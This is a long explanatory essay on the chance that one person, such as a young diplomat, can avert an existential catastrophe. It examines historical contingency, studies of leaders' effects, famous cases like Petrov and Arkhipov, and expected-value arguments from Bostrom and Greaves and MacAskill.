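# One person's chance of preventing an existential catastrophe, and how to weigh small chances of very large payoffs

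## The question and the quantities it turns on

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or another event that permanently destroys most of the potential value of humanity's future. Some people choose a career or donate money in the hope of making such a catastrophe less likely. Whether one person has good reason to do this is a question for ethics and for decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. One view is that the effort is close to futile, because history depends on so many accidents that a single person is very unlikely to determine its course. Another is that a large enough payoff can justify a project even if its chance of success is small. A third is that very small probabilities should not guide choice, however large the payoff.

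In *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2026) presents the problem as a career choice. A young person who wants to do good is thinking of joining her country's diplomatic service to lower the risk of nuclear war. Her other options include, to add a detail to Tarsney's example, a job with an organisation that runs public health programmes in poor countries, where she can be fairly confident of saving lives. As a diplomat she will very probably not prevent a global nuclear war, but if she did, the good would be enormous. How much of the surer good should she give up for that chance?

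The health job is a *safe bet*, an option that is sure or likely to do a moderate amount of good. The diplomatic career is a *long shot*, an option with a small probability of doing a very large amount of good. In the simplest version of such a choice, the safe bet is certain to do its good, and the long shot does either a huge amount of good or none. The choice Tarsney's diplomat faces is less simple, because her career would at most shift a little probability from a much worse outcome to a much better one, without guaranteeing a world free of nuclear war. Choosing it would also mean a serious loss, including the lives she would have saved in the health job.

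### What counts as an existential catastrophe

On his site *Existential Risk*, Nick Bostrom defines the term to cover both the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life and "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, explains why extinction alone is the wrong test. Humanity will die out some day in any case, if only when the universe runs down, so the worry can only be about dying out early. Some of the worst outcomes also leave people alive. Greaves's examples include a nuclear war or pandemic whose survivors live at subsistence level and never rebuild an advanced civilisation, and a totalitarian regime that uses new technology to take permanent control of the whole world.

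To cover such cases, Greaves considers defining an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future. She accepts that "large" is vague. It could mean 90%, and she thinks 50% is reasonable too. The definition uses expected value because people living under a new world dictatorship couldn't be certain it would last. If the definition required the value to actually be lost, people might have to wait centuries to learn whether a catastrophe had happened.

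Not everyone agrees that an early end for humanity would be a very great loss. Greaves notes that the claim follows naturally if the goodness of a world is the sum of the welfare of everyone who ever lives in it. Other theories of the value of future people make the claim less clear, and some writers think that humans do so much harm to other animals that early extinction would be a gain. These disputes affect how much is at stake for the diplomat, but not her probabilities.

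### Baseline risk and the chance of being decisive

In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked 110 specialists and 41 "superforecasters", people with a strong record of accurate prediction, for the probability that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median specialist answered 5% and the median superforecaster 1%. Ten million people is little more than 0.1% of the world's population, so an *existential* nuclear catastrophe should be less likely than either estimate.

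Forecasts like these are estimates of the *baseline risk*, the probability of the catastrophe if the person does nothing about it. (The forecasters did not subtract the young diplomat's contribution, but one applicant more or less would hardly have moved their answers.)

The survey that gave the 5% baseline also gives a rough idea of how much of that risk an organised effort could remove. One of the two policies that respondents liked best was a crisis communications network, a secure link between the leaders of all nuclear-armed states. The median expert thought the network would cut the risk by a quarter and had a 15% chance of being created, or 25% if someone put $500 million behind it. That 10-point increase lowers the risk by 5% × 25% × 10%, which is 0.125 of a percentage point, or 1 in 800. The superforecasters' medians (a 1% risk, a 15% cut, and a rise from 10% to 18%) give about 1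 in 8,300. The arithmetic is crude, because a product of medians need not be any single respondent's forecast. On these figures, a $500 million campaign would remove a fortieth of the baseline risk or less, and the diplomat would be only one of the people it needs.

The relevant quantity for her own choice is her *chance of being decisive*, the probability that her effort averts a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened. She is not decisive if the talks would have succeeded without her, however well she did her job, or if the war happens anyway.

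Her effort may also backfire. She might misread a signal that the person who would otherwise have held her post would have read correctly, and a war might follow. The *net change in risk* is her chance of being decisive minus her chance of causing a catastrophe that would not otherwise have happened. A positive figure means that she makes the catastrophe less likely, although the term may suggest the opposite.

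To use an invented number, suppose the coming decades could take ten million equally likely courses. We can sort these by what happens with and without her in the service.

| | Catastrophe if she joins | No catastrophe if she joins |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Catastrophe if she stays out** | 99,997 | 3 |
| **No catastrophe if she stays out** | 1 | 9,899,999 |

The top row adds up to 100,000 cases out of ten million, which is a baseline risk of 1%. Her chance of being decisive is 3 in ten million and her chance of causing a catastrophe is 1 in ten million, so on net she lowers the risk by 2 in ten million. The totals give the same answer, since the catastrophe happens in 100,000 cases without her and in 99,998 with her. The 99,997 cases in which it happens either way are in both totals, so they cancel out.

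The baseline risk sets a maximum on her chance of being decisive, since she cannot avert a catastrophe that was not coming, but it sets no minimum. If the world were far more dangerous, with 4.9 million cases moved from the bottom right of the table to the top left, the baseline risk would be 50%, but the 3 and the 1 would not change.

People do confuse the two, and Thornley (2026) wrote a story to distinguish them in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of catastrophe from AI, and a Pascal's mugging is an offer that pairs a tiny probability with a payoff so large that its expected value seems to require accepting.) In the story, God will flip a coin at the end of time. If it lands heads, everyone goes to heaven, and if it lands tails, everyone goes to hell. A stranger tells a passer-by that he can make the coin land heads,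 and will do so in exchange for the passer-by's wallet. The passer-by thinks there is one chance in a "bajillion" that the stranger is telling the truth. The stranger points out that the coin will decide the fate of ten bajillion people. The passer-by objects that this looks a lot like a Pascal's mugging. The stranger replies that it can't be one, because the outcome he is promising to avert has a probability of 50%.

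This is no reason to hand over the wallet, because the 50% is the baseline risk. Handing it over has at most a one in a bajillion chance of changing where everyone goes, and strictly about half that, because the coin might have landed heads anyway. The point doesn't depend on the theology. A commenter on Thornley's post replaces the coin with an asteroid that has a 50% chance of hitting the Earth, and the offer is no better.

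Thornley was criticising an argument about work to prevent an AI catastrophe. Critics call such work a Pascal's mugging, and some of its defenders answer that it cannot be one because p(doom) is high. Thornley rejects this answer, but he also rejects the criticism, because he thinks one person's chance of averting such a catastrophe is not that small. A commenter defended the answer by saying that people who give it are usually talking about what a government or a society should do. This matters because getting from a high risk to a reason for acting requires a further premise, which depends on who is acting. It is fairly safe to assume that if the risk is high, the world has a high chance of averting it, but the same assumption about one individual is, as someone replied in the same thread, much too doubtful to leave unstated. The diplomat is in the individual's position, though a foreign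 ministry deciding whether to fund a whole programme of arms control may not be.

### The expected gain

The *expected value* of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. "Expected" here does not mean "likely". *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* illustrates the difference with the fear that a particle collider, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), might destroy the Earth. In everyday speech, people expect an experiment with a tiny chance of disaster to kill nobody. The statistical expectation is the probability of the disaster times the number of people alive, then about 6 billion. The paper calculates that one published bound on the risk still allowed up to 120 expected deaths over ten years. This corresponds to a 1 in 50 million chance of disaster, so the most likely number of deaths was, by far, zero.

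For a person who is thinking of working against a catastrophe, the sum reduces to a short formula:

expected gain = net change in risk × value at stake

The value at stake is the difference in value between a future without the catastrophe and one with it. The formula leaves out any other good or harm the person does, which would need to be added separately. It also assumes that a catastrophe she causes would be as bad as one she prevents.

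If we count only the 8 billion or so people alive today, the table's net change of 2 in ten million gives an expected gain of 1,600 lives. If the health job would save 500 people for certain, the diplomatic career has more than three times its expected value. They would break even at a net change of 1 in 16 million, which is 500 divided by 8 billion. Tarsney's earlier paper, *Exceeding Expectations* (2018), uses the simplest version of this comparison. A safe bet saves one life, a long shot has a probability *p* of a payoff worth *a* lives, and the long shot has the greater expected value whenever *a* × *p* is more than 1. Counting future generations makes *a* far larger. Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) argues that, on many theories of value, even relatively small reductions in risk then have enormous expected value.

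The figure of 1,600 lives is an average over the ten million courses of events in the table, and the diplomat doesn't save exactly 1,600 people in any of them. In 9,999,996, her career makes no difference to whether the catastrophe happens. In three she prevents it and saves everyone, and in the remaining one she causes the catastrophe.

### Two questions

How small is the chance? And how much should a chance that small count?

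The first question is about how the world works, such as how wars start and stop, how much one official can affect, and how often well-meant efforts go wrong. Evidence can help answer it, even if that evidence is poor. The second question is how a reasonable person should choose once she has her probabilities, and no amount of knowledge about diplomacy will answer it.

People can agree on the first question and disagree on the second. Suppose the young woman consults two friends who both accept every number in the table. One thinks she should maximise expected value and tells her to join the service. The other thinks 2 in ten million is too small a probability to base a career on and tells her to take the health job. More data on nuclear risk will not resolve their disagreement unless it changes the probability a great deal. Conversely, two friends who both maximise expected value will give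 opposite advice if one puts the net change at 2 in ten million and the other at 2 in ten billion, because the expected gain falls from 1,600 lives to 1.6 at the lower figure.

A small probability doesn't settle the second question by itself. According to *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, an engine failure leads to a fatal crash on fewer than one flight in a million, and a pilot who skips a briefing or a training session will usually get by without it. Each precaution therefore removes only a small part of an already tiny risk. Yet most people admire pilots who prepare carefully for emergencies they will probably never meet. Perhaps that is because the precautions, repeated over millions of flights, almost certainly save lives, while the diplomat can't be nearly as sure that her one career will. Anyone who admires the pilots but thinks her chance should count for less still has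 to explain why.

The claim that history is too accidental for one person to steer is an answer to the first question. If it is right, the figure of 3 in ten million for the diplomat may be far too high.

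## The view that history is too accidental for one person's effort to be decisive

This view starts from *historical contingency*, the dependence of large outcomes on small events that could easily have gone otherwise. On 8 November 1939, Adolf Hitler cut short a speech in a Munich beer hall because fog had ruled out flying back to Berlin and he had to catch a train. Thirteen minutes after he left, a bomb exploded next to the platform where he had spoken. If the night had been clear, he would probably have died two months into the Second World War. The war would then very likely have gone differently, though nobody can say how.

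Applied to the young diplomat, the argument runs as follows.

1. Whether an existential catastrophe happens depends on countless small events and on the choices of many other people.
2. Her effort will decide the matter only if those events and choices line up in a particular way.
3. Nobody can foresee whether they will line up in that way.
4. So, at the time she chooses her career, her chance of being decisive is tiny.

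The second premise is easier to judge with the details filled in. For the diplomat to prevent a nuclear war, a crisis has to arise in the region she works on. It has to be bad enough to end in war without her, but not so bad that it ends in war anyway. She has to notice something that the person who would otherwise have held her post would have missed, and her superiors have to listen to her. If each of these four conditions has a probability of 1 in 20 given the ones before it, the probability of all four is 1 in 160,000. (The 1 in 20 is invented.)

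This kind of multiplication can mislead, because almost anything looks improbable if we list enough conditions for it. She could also be decisive in many different ways, and her total chance is the sum of their probabilities. The argument works only if that sum is small, and the improbability of any one story doesn't show that it is.

The third premise doesn't either. Nobody can foresee how a coin will land, but the chance of heads is still a half. If the diplomat can't foresee which crises will matter, she can't save her effort for them, so her chance is lower than that of someone who could. But we can't infer from this how low her chance is, and we have to calculate how much randomness reduces it.

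### Small disturbances and who comes to exist

Human reproduction offers striking evidence that history depends on accidents. Which child a couple conceives depends on which of a hundred million or more genetically different sperm reaches the egg, and a delay of a few minutes is enough to change which one does. A different sperm would produce a child who resembles the first about as much as a sibling would, and who is of the other sex about half the time. If Hitler's parents had had sex a little later on the day they conceived him in the summer of 1888, they would very likely have had a different child, or conceived none that month.

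It takes little to cause such a change. About 130 million births a year means 260 million parents among 8 billion people, so on an average day roughly one person in 11,000 conceives a child who will later be born. Suppose the diplomat's meetings and phone calls slightly alter the timing of one other person's day, every day. After about thirty years she will, on average, have changed the identity of one child. The people whose days she disturbed will also have disturbed other people's days, and the new child will grow up to do the same. After a few generations, there may be hardly anyone alive who would have existed if she had taken the health job.

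This supports the first premise, at least for distant catastrophes. If a crisis in 2150 depends on the character of a president, she may exist only because a lunch in the 2020s ran late. The example applies much less to a nuclear war in the next twenty years, because nearly everyone who would help start or stop it is already alive. Some broad features of the future may also stay the same even if entirely different people are born, just as a different set of people would presumably still have learned to make steel.

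Taken literally, the example makes the diplomat more likely to be decisive. If her choice changes who lives later, whether a catastrophe happens with her in the service is almost independent of whether one happens without her. Suppose the risk is 1% in each case. There is then nearly a 1% chance that a catastrophe would happen without her but not with her, which is thousands of times her chance in the earlier table. There is an equal chance that she accidentally causes one, so the net change in risk is about zero. She would have the same two chances if she never did any work. People who say that history is too accidental for her to be decisive must therefore mean that her effort is very unlikely to prevent a catastrophe in something like the way she intends.

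*Fluke* (2024), a popular defence of contingency by the political scientist Brian Klaas, opens with a holiday that Henry Stimson and his wife took in Kyoto in 1926. They liked the city, and in 1945 Stimson, by then the American Secretary of War, insisted on taking it off the list of targets for the atomic bomb. The first bomb fell on Hiroshima. The second was meant for Kokura, but the crew couldn't see the city through cloud and smoke, and dropped it on Nagasaki. The cloud is a stronger example of contingency than the holiday, which may have mattered less than the story suggests, since Stimson also argued that destroying Kyoto would embitter the Japanese against America after the war.

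Klaas thinks that each of us influences everything and controls nothing, and he finds this encouraging because it means that whatever we do matters. But influence without control is of little use to the diplomat. The Stimsons' holiday in Kyoto, for example, may have saved a great many people there, though the couple could not have taken it for that purpose.

### The opposite picture: deep forces and replaceable people

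Another argument for the same conclusion, which people often confuse with the first, is that large outcomes follow from deep forces such as economic interests and the state of technology. Individuals act on these forces, but if one person drops out, someone else will do much the same thing. On this view, the diplomat's effort would make little difference because she is replaceable.

Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, trace this idea to Tolstoy, who thought so-called great men had no real influence on the events named after them, and to Marx, who thought leaders could choose, but only among options that history had already fixed. They put Thomas Carlyle, who thought a few great individuals drive history, at the other extreme. The sociologist Max Weber came in between, arguing that exceptional leaders can have a large effect where no bureaucracy or settled custom stands in their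 way.

Some of the best evidence for replaceability comes from science. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone at the US patent office on the same day in 1876. William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed about 150 such cases in 1922, and the sociologist Robert Merton built a theory on them. Merton (1963) notes that people of every profession and political persuasion had been pointing out these "multiples" for a century and a half, which suggests that several people arrived at the idea of multiple discovery independently.

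Merton went further and claimed that *all* scientific discoveries are multiples in principle, so that the discoveries only one person made are the ones that need a special explanation. *Classics in Historiography of Science* gives one of his reasons, which is that Henry Cavendish left many of his findings unpublished and other scientists later made them again without knowing of his work. The historian John Hedley Brooke describes another, which is that scientists worry so much about being first. They would have no need to hurry if they didn't expect someone else to make the same discovery, and a discovery with only one discoverer may just be one where the rivals stopped when they heard the news. Darwin published his theory of natural selection when he did because Alfred Russel Wallace had sent him nearly the same theory.

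The historian of science Derek de Solla Price pointed out that luck alone would produce plenty of multiples. If a thousand blindfolded people reach into a tree with a thousand apples, and each person is equally likely to touch any apple, then on average about 368 apples will have no hand on them, 368 will have one, and 264 will have two or more. So a long list of multiples is compatible with a world in which more than a third of the discoveries possible at a given time go unmade. But if another thousand people reach in, they will find nearly two thirds of the apples that the first group missed. In this model, removing one scientist usually delays a discovery rather than preventing it for good.

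Works of art are different. If George Eliot had died young, nobody else would have written *Middlemarch*. Averting a war could resemble either case. Any competent official might have negotiated a particular treaty, while a particular act of restraint might have depended on one person's temperament. People in most jobs, including the diplomat, are also replaceable in a more ordinary way, because another applicant would have got the post. Her contribution is then the difference between what she achieves and what the next candidate would have achieved, which could be small even if the post is important.

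The contingency and replaceability views of history can't both be right about the same outcome. If we could remove one person from the past and let events run again, then on the contingency view the outcome could well be different, in ways nobody could have guessed. On the replaceability view it would be the same, perhaps a few years later and under someone else's name. Each case in which a trivial accident changed everything supports contingency over replaceability, and each case of simultaneous discovery supports the reverse.

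Both pictures imply that the diplomat's chance is small. If history is contingent, she can't tell which of her actions will help, and if people are replaceable, her actions will hardly change anything. But someone who can't decide between the pictures can't safely conclude that her chance is small, because the truth may lie between them. An outcome might be open enough for one person to change it and orderly enough for her to see roughly how, and she might be one of only a few people in a position to try. The question is how often such situations occur.

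### Leaders who died in office

National leaders are a good test of this view, since few people have more power. If even they make no difference, the diplomat is unlikely to make one.

A leader's effect on economic growth is hard to measure because changes of leader are rarely accidental. Voters remove governments in recessions, so if growth picks up under a new president, the recovery might have come anyway. Jones and Olken avoided this problem by studying leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents, on the assumption that the timing of these deaths was unrelated to the economy. In records of 1,108 leaders in 130 countries since 1945, they found 57 such deaths with enough economic data from the years before and after. For each death, they compared the country's average growth in the five years before with its average in the five years after, and tested whether the change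 was larger than the country's usual variation in growth.

Changes in growth after the deaths of 57 national leaders had a variance 31% higher than normal. Replacing an average leader with one who is a standard deviation better, or better than about five leaders in six, raises growth by an estimated 1.5 percentage points a year, which is a very large effect. China's economy grew by 1.7% a year under Mao and by 5.9% a year afterwards, but a single case could be a coincidence, and growth hardly changed after many of the 57 deaths.

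This result counts against strict replaceability, because a leader's death shouldn't matter if successors simply carry on what deep forces require. It also fits the contingency argument rather well. Deaths from causes such as heart attacks changed the course of national economies, and nobody could have predicted in which direction, since the average change across all 57 deaths was almost exactly zero and neither the leader's age nor time in office helped to predict it.

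The effect on growth came from autocracies, where the estimate rises to 2.1 points a year. It was strongest where no party or legislature limited the leader, and leaders' deaths in democracies had no detectable effect. Jones and Olken take this as support for Weber. They also looked for changes in wars and civil wars, which matter more to the diplomat than growth does, and found nothing unusual. But wars are rare, and they warn that 57 deaths may be too few to reveal an effect.

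Berry and Fowler (2021), in *Leadership or luck?*, tested the same question using all leaders, not just those who died. They measured how well who led a country accounts for its growth, then shuffled the order of its leaders and measured again. If leaders don't matter, the true order should fit no better than a shuffled one. It fitted better than all but 3 of 1,000 shuffles. They estimate that differences between leaders explain about 24% of the variation in growth within countries, and their figure for an above-average leader is again about 1.5 points a year. Like Jones and Olken, they found little sign of an effect in democracies.

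Their results for less powerful people are more relevant to a diplomat. American state governors seem to affect crime and public finances but not incomes or employment. Berry and Fowler found no effect of mayors on anything they measured, including crime, and for the chief executives of large companies they found an effect on only one of nine outcomes, how much cash the firm held. (Sports coaches, on the other hand, matter a good deal.)

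The null results do not prove that mayors and executives have no effect. The test compares leaders with one another, so if cities always elect equally able mayors, it will find no effect even when each of them does a great deal of good. Berry and Fowler suggest that something like this may be true of democracies. The results still suggest a lower chance that the diplomat will be decisive, because that chance also depends on how she differs from whoever would replace her. However, yearly statistics would not capture the effect of an official who does an ordinary job for thirty years and prevents a war on one afternoon.

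A second study is closer to questions of war and government. Jones and Olken (2009), in *Hit or Miss?*, compared assassination attempts that killed a national leader with attempts that failed. Who becomes a target isn't random, but once someone has fired, whether the leader dies often depends on luck. They collected about 300 attempts since 1875, roughly a fifth of which succeeded. When an assassin killed an autocrat, the country was more likely to move towards democracy, and to stay there, than when the assassin missed. They concluded that small sources of randomness "can have a pronounced effect on history".

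An assassin is also one person whose effort made a difference, and the argument has to account for that. Most attempts fail, but a success rate of one in five is far from tiny. However, this is the chance of killing the leader once an attempt takes place, not the chance of achieving what the assassin wanted. It also excludes the many people who would have liked to try but never got near.

### Running history more than once

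Studies of leaders have to infer what would have happened otherwise, but an experiment with pop songs could observe it directly. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) describes a website where 14,341 people, mostly teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them, and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The site randomly divided the rest into eight "worlds" and also showed them how often earlier visitors in their own world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads in every world, so the experiment produced eight histories with the same songs and the same kind of audience.

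The songs' popularity differed from world to world. The researchers measured a song's quality by its popularity among people who couldn't see the download counts. By this measure the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Watts later gave the example of "Lockdown", by the band 52metro, which ranked 26th of the 48 songs in quality but finished first in one world and 40th in another. Popular songs were also further ahead of the rest when people could see the counts. Both this gap and the differences between worlds grew when the site listed the songs in order of downloads. Salganik and Watts (2009) repeated the experiment with a rather different group of participants and got similar results.

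Luck can therefore shape outcomes even without bombs or fog. When people pay attention to each other, an early lead that arises by luck attracts more followers. In the experiment, though, even a lot of luck was unlikely to make the worst songs succeed. Salganik and colleagues think that knowing more about the songs or the audience would not have made the winner among the middling songs predictable.

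A follow-up experiment complicates the pessimistic conclusion. *Leading the Herd Astray* reversed the songs' true popularity, so that 12,207 participants saw the least popular ones at the top. For most songs, the false popularity became real. The researchers could steer the outcome because it depended on accidents. However, the very best songs eventually recovered, and the researchers could rewrite all the download counts at once, while an ordinary participant could only add one download. The diplomat's influence depends on her job, but in most weeks of most diplomatic careers she is surely more like a participant than a researcher.

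### Four people who may have saved millions

In response, people who think one person can be decisive often point to someone who was, and four names come up repeatedly.

Norman Borlaug was an American plant breeder who began work in Mexico in 1944 and developed short, disease-resistant wheat with very high yields. India and Pakistan adopted it in the 1960s, and their harvests rose sharply. He won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1970, and admirers credit him with saving a billion lives. But Borlaug took the genes for short stems from a Japanese variety, Norin 10, which another American breeder, Orville Vogel, had already crossed with American wheat. In 1966 a separate group in the Philippines released a short, high-yielding rice. Other breeders were so close that someone else would probably have produced similar wheat before long. Crediting him with a billion lives also means assuming that governments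 facing famine would have found no other way to feed people.

Viktor Zhdanov, a Soviet virologist, persuaded the World Health Organization to try to eradicate smallpox, which killed some 300 million people in the twentieth century. He proposed this in 1958, member states agreed the following year, and the last natural case occurred in 1977. But Zhdanov had forerunners. Brock Chisholm, the organisation's first director-general, had proposed eradication in 1953 and failed to win support, and health officials in the Americas were already trying to eliminate the disease from their region. Zhdanov's campaign made slow progress until 1967, when the organisation gave it more money and put Donald Henderson in charge.

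Both men seem to have brought forward something that would have happened anyway. This is much less than the legends claim, but it can still be enormous. Smallpox was killing around two million people a year in the mid-1960s, so if Zhdanov sped up eradication by one year, he saved about two million lives. There is less room for this kind of partial success with an existential catastrophe, though a person who delays one gives others time to prevent it.

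The other two cases are about nuclear war. On 26 September 1983 Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet early-warning centre when the computers reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Petrov judged that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles and told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He was right, because sunlight on clouds had registered as rocket exhaust. Nobody can rule out that a war would have followed if he had reported an attack, since tensions were very high three weeks after a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner. But Petrov had no authority to launch anything, and the system had other chances to catch the mistake. His superiors would have had to believe the report, and the leadership would have had to order a strike even though Soviet ground radar would have shown nothing.

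Vasily Arkhipov was a senior officer aboard the Soviet submarine B-59 during the Cuban missile crisis. On 27 October 1962, American ships were dropping small charges to force the submarine to the surface, without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. According to Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on board, the exhausted captain believed that war might have begun and ordered his crew to prepare the torpedo, and Arkhipov helped calm him down. Most of the story rests on Orlov's memory, and other Soviet submariners have doubted that the captain came so close to firing.

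Even if he did, several more things must be true for Arkhipov to have saved the world. Suppose there was a 50% chance that the captain would have fired without him, and a 50% chance that firing would have led to all-out nuclear war. Suppose also that such a war had a 10% chance of being an existential catastrophe, since many people, especially in the southern hemisphere, would have survived it. Then there is a 25% chance that Arkhipov prevented a nuclear war and a 2.5% chance that he prevented an existential catastrophe. Readers can substitute their own numbers. Arkhipov deserves great admiration on any of them, but he probably did not literally save the world.

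### Decisive people in hindsight

If we grant that all four were decisive, despite these doubts, then the contingency argument can't prove that individuals never matter. In fact, it implies that we should expect people like Petrov, because if large outcomes depend on small events, some of those events will be people's actions.

But we know these names because historians and journalists started from the outcome and worked back to the person. Thousands of other officers watched similar screens during the Cold War on nights when nothing happened, and many scientists bred crops that never left the research station. The famous cases show that one person can be decisive, but we can't estimate the chance of that without knowing how many people were in similar positions. The cases are also biased because they could never include a mistake that caused human extinction, since nobody would be left to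 describe it.

It is hard to identify the people who mattered, even in hindsight. In *Leader Value Added*, Easterly and Pennings (2020) accepted that leaders matter for growth in general and tried to work out which ones do. Of 650 leaders who had served for at least three years, only about 45 had an effect that they could distinguish from zero, and many of those were unexpected. Seretse Khama of Botswana, who is famous, ranks first, but the leader with the most clearly harmful effect is Raoul Cédras, a largely forgotten general who took power in Haiti and brought on crippling sanctions. Economic growth under a leader was a worse guide to that leader's effect than assuming that all leaders are the same. Since economists struggle to identify influential leaders even with decades of data, a careers adviser has little chance of predicting who will make a difference.

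Success also looks more predictable afterwards than it was. In the music experiment, the participants in each world came to agree about which songs were good, so someone who saw only one world might have concluded that its winner was bound to win. Similarly, nobody had put Petrov at that desk on that night because he was the right man to judge the alarm, though he may have been. He had some training as an engineer, and he later said that his colleagues were all professional soldiers who would have passed the alarm on.

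None of this shows that one person's chance of being decisive was tiny beforehand, because that depends on how many people were in a similar position. If 5,000 Soviet and American officers kept this kind of watch during the Cold War (an invented figure), and there is a 1 in 10 chance that Petrov averted a nuclear war and no other watch officer did, then a new recruit to the job had about a 1 in 50,000 chance of doing so. This is more than sixty times the diplomat's chance of being decisive in the earlier table, although hers was a chance of averting an existential catastrophe, which is rarer than a war. The comparison also overstates the recruit's chance, because we chose to count watch officers only after hearing about Petrov. If we count everyone whose job could conceivably have mattered in a nuclear crisis, including submariners, interpreters and junior diplomats, there might be 5 million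 of them, and one such case would give each a 1 in 50 million chance.

A careers adviser in 1970 could have predicted that one person's judgement might matter at an early-warning centre, and that someone in a wheat laboratory would not be in a position to stop a nuclear war, even though she couldn't have predicted the false alarm of 1983 or who would be on duty. That kind of foresight narrows down where a decisive person might work, without identifying who it will be.

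## The view that a large enough payoff justifies a small chance

Someone can accept that the diplomat will almost certainly make no difference and still think she should join the service, because her expected gain can be large even if her chance is tiny. If we count only people alive today, a net reduction in risk of 2 in ten million would save more lives in expectation than the 500 she would save in the health job. If history is so accidental that the true figure is a thousand times smaller, it would save fewer. But people who hold this view usually count future generations too, and then even the smaller figure is more than enough to favor the diplomatic career.

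### Bostrom's calculation

The best-known version is in Bostrom's 2013 article. He supposes that the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and sustains a billion people throughout. If each of them lives for a century, this makes 10¹⁶ lives, or ten million centuries of a billion lives each. He then asks what it would be worth to lower the risk of existential catastrophe by one millionth of one percentage point. A percentage point is 10⁻², and a millionth of that is 10⁻⁸, so the expected gain is

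10⁻⁸ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁸ lives,

which is 100 million, or a hundred times a million.

On the same assumptions, the diplomat's 2 in ten million chance is worth 2 billion lives. It would have to be about four million times smaller for her job to be worth the same as the health job. Bostrom considers 10¹⁶ conservative because it leaves out people living anywhere but on Earth, although there are serious doubts about whether the future will contain anything like that many lives. Nearly all of those lives would belong to people who would otherwise never exist. The calculation treats the loss of such a life as equal to the death of someone alive now, which not everyone accepts.

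Bostrom had used similar reasoning ten years earlier to compare safety with speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so humanity would lose less than 1% of the available time if it settled space 10 million years late. He concluded that, from a utilitarian point of view, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

### What the same money could do elsewhere

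Bostrom's calculation gives the value of a reduction in risk, but not a way to achieve it or the cost of doing so. Greaves and MacAskill (2021) try to fill this gap in *The case for strong longtermism*. *Strong longtermism* is the thesis that, in the most important decisions people face today, every option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good there than in the near future. They define the far future as starting about a century from now, and the decisions they consider are how to spend unrestricted money and which career to choose.

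To support the thesis, they need an intervention that does more expected good than the best way of helping people now. Their benchmark is insecticide-treated bednets, which prevent one death from malaria for about every $4,000 spent, or 0.025 deaths per $100. They compare this with several ways of reducing existential risk, using three estimates of the expected number of future lives. The table gives the expected lives saved per $100.

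| | 10¹⁴ future lives | 10¹⁸ future lives | 10²⁴ future lives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Bednets** | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| **Finding the remaining large asteroids** | 0.00003 | 0.3 | 300,000 |
| **Preparing for pandemics** | 0.02 | 200 | 200 million |
| **Making advanced AI safer** | 100 | 1 million | 1 trillion |

The chance that an undiscovered asteroid more than 10 kilometres wide will hit the Earth in the next century is about 1 in 150 million. Greaves and MacAskill assume that such an impact would have a 1% chance of causing human extinction and that advance warning would cut this chance by a twentieth. Multiplying the three numbers gives a reduction in extinction risk of 1 in 300 billion. Finding the asteroids would cost up to $1.2 billion, so each $100 reduces the risk by about 3 × 10⁻¹⁹. If there would be 10¹⁸ future lives, that $100 saves an expected 0.3 of a life, twelve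 times as much as the same money spent on bednets.

The evidence gets weaker further down the table. Astronomers can count asteroids, but the AI figures are based on the assumptions that the chance of catastrophe this century is 0.1% and that $1 billion would prevent one in a hundred such catastrophes. Greaves and MacAskill consider both cautious, but they admit that no hard quantitative evidence exists. AI is the only long shot that beats bednets on all three estimates, but its cost-effectiveness also depends the most on judgement.

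### Why multiply by the probability?

Wilkinson (2022), in *The unexpected value of the future*, identifies three claims behind arguments of this kind. The first is that a life has the same value whenever and wherever someone lives it. The second is that one outcome is better than another if the lives in it have greater total value. The third is that the best option is the one with the highest expected value. Someone could accept the first two claims, and so agree that losing 10¹⁶ lives is 10¹⁶ times as bad as losing one, but reject the third and refuse to multiply that number by a probability of 10⁻⁸.

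One reason to multiply a payoff by its probability is concern for each person. *Tiny probabilities of great value* compares Charity A, which saves one person for certain, with Charity B, which has a 1% chance of saving 1,000. To extend the example, suppose the same 1,000 people are in danger either way and Charity A will pick one of them at random to save. Each person then has a 0.1% chance of survival if the donor gives to A and a 1% chance if she gives to B. All of them would want her to choose B. If she cares about each of them equally, it is hard to see why she should overrule them, so she should choose B even though it will probably save nobody.

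This argument works even if the choice arises only once, and it works just as well with a smaller chance of saving a larger group. But the same people must stand to benefit from either option. If Charity A would save one particular person, that person would want the donor to choose A. The diplomat's choice is more like this case, because the patients she would treat in the health job may be different from most of the people she would save by preventing a war. Most of the 10¹⁶ people in Bostrom's calculation don't exist yet, so she can't improve their chance of survival, unless we count their chance of being born.

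The other common reason is that expected value is the average result we would get over many attempts. Philanthropy is the clearest example. In *Hits-based giving*, Karnofsky (2016) explained why Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that became Coefficient Giving in November 2025, was willing to fund projects that were more than 90% likely to fail. He suspected that a few enormous successes, or "hits", account for much of philanthropy's good and make up for many failures. In his simplified example, a $1 million grant that is certain to prevent 500 early deaths is just as promising as one with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000.

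Now suppose the risky grant would prevent 10,000 deaths if it worked, which doubles its expected value. A funder who makes only one such grant has a 90% chance of achieving nothing. If she makes a hundred and they succeed or fail independently, she has about a 94% chance of preventing more deaths than a hundred safe grants would. A funder with a large budget can therefore be fairly sure of doing better with risky grants, even if she doesn't care about expected value for its own sake.

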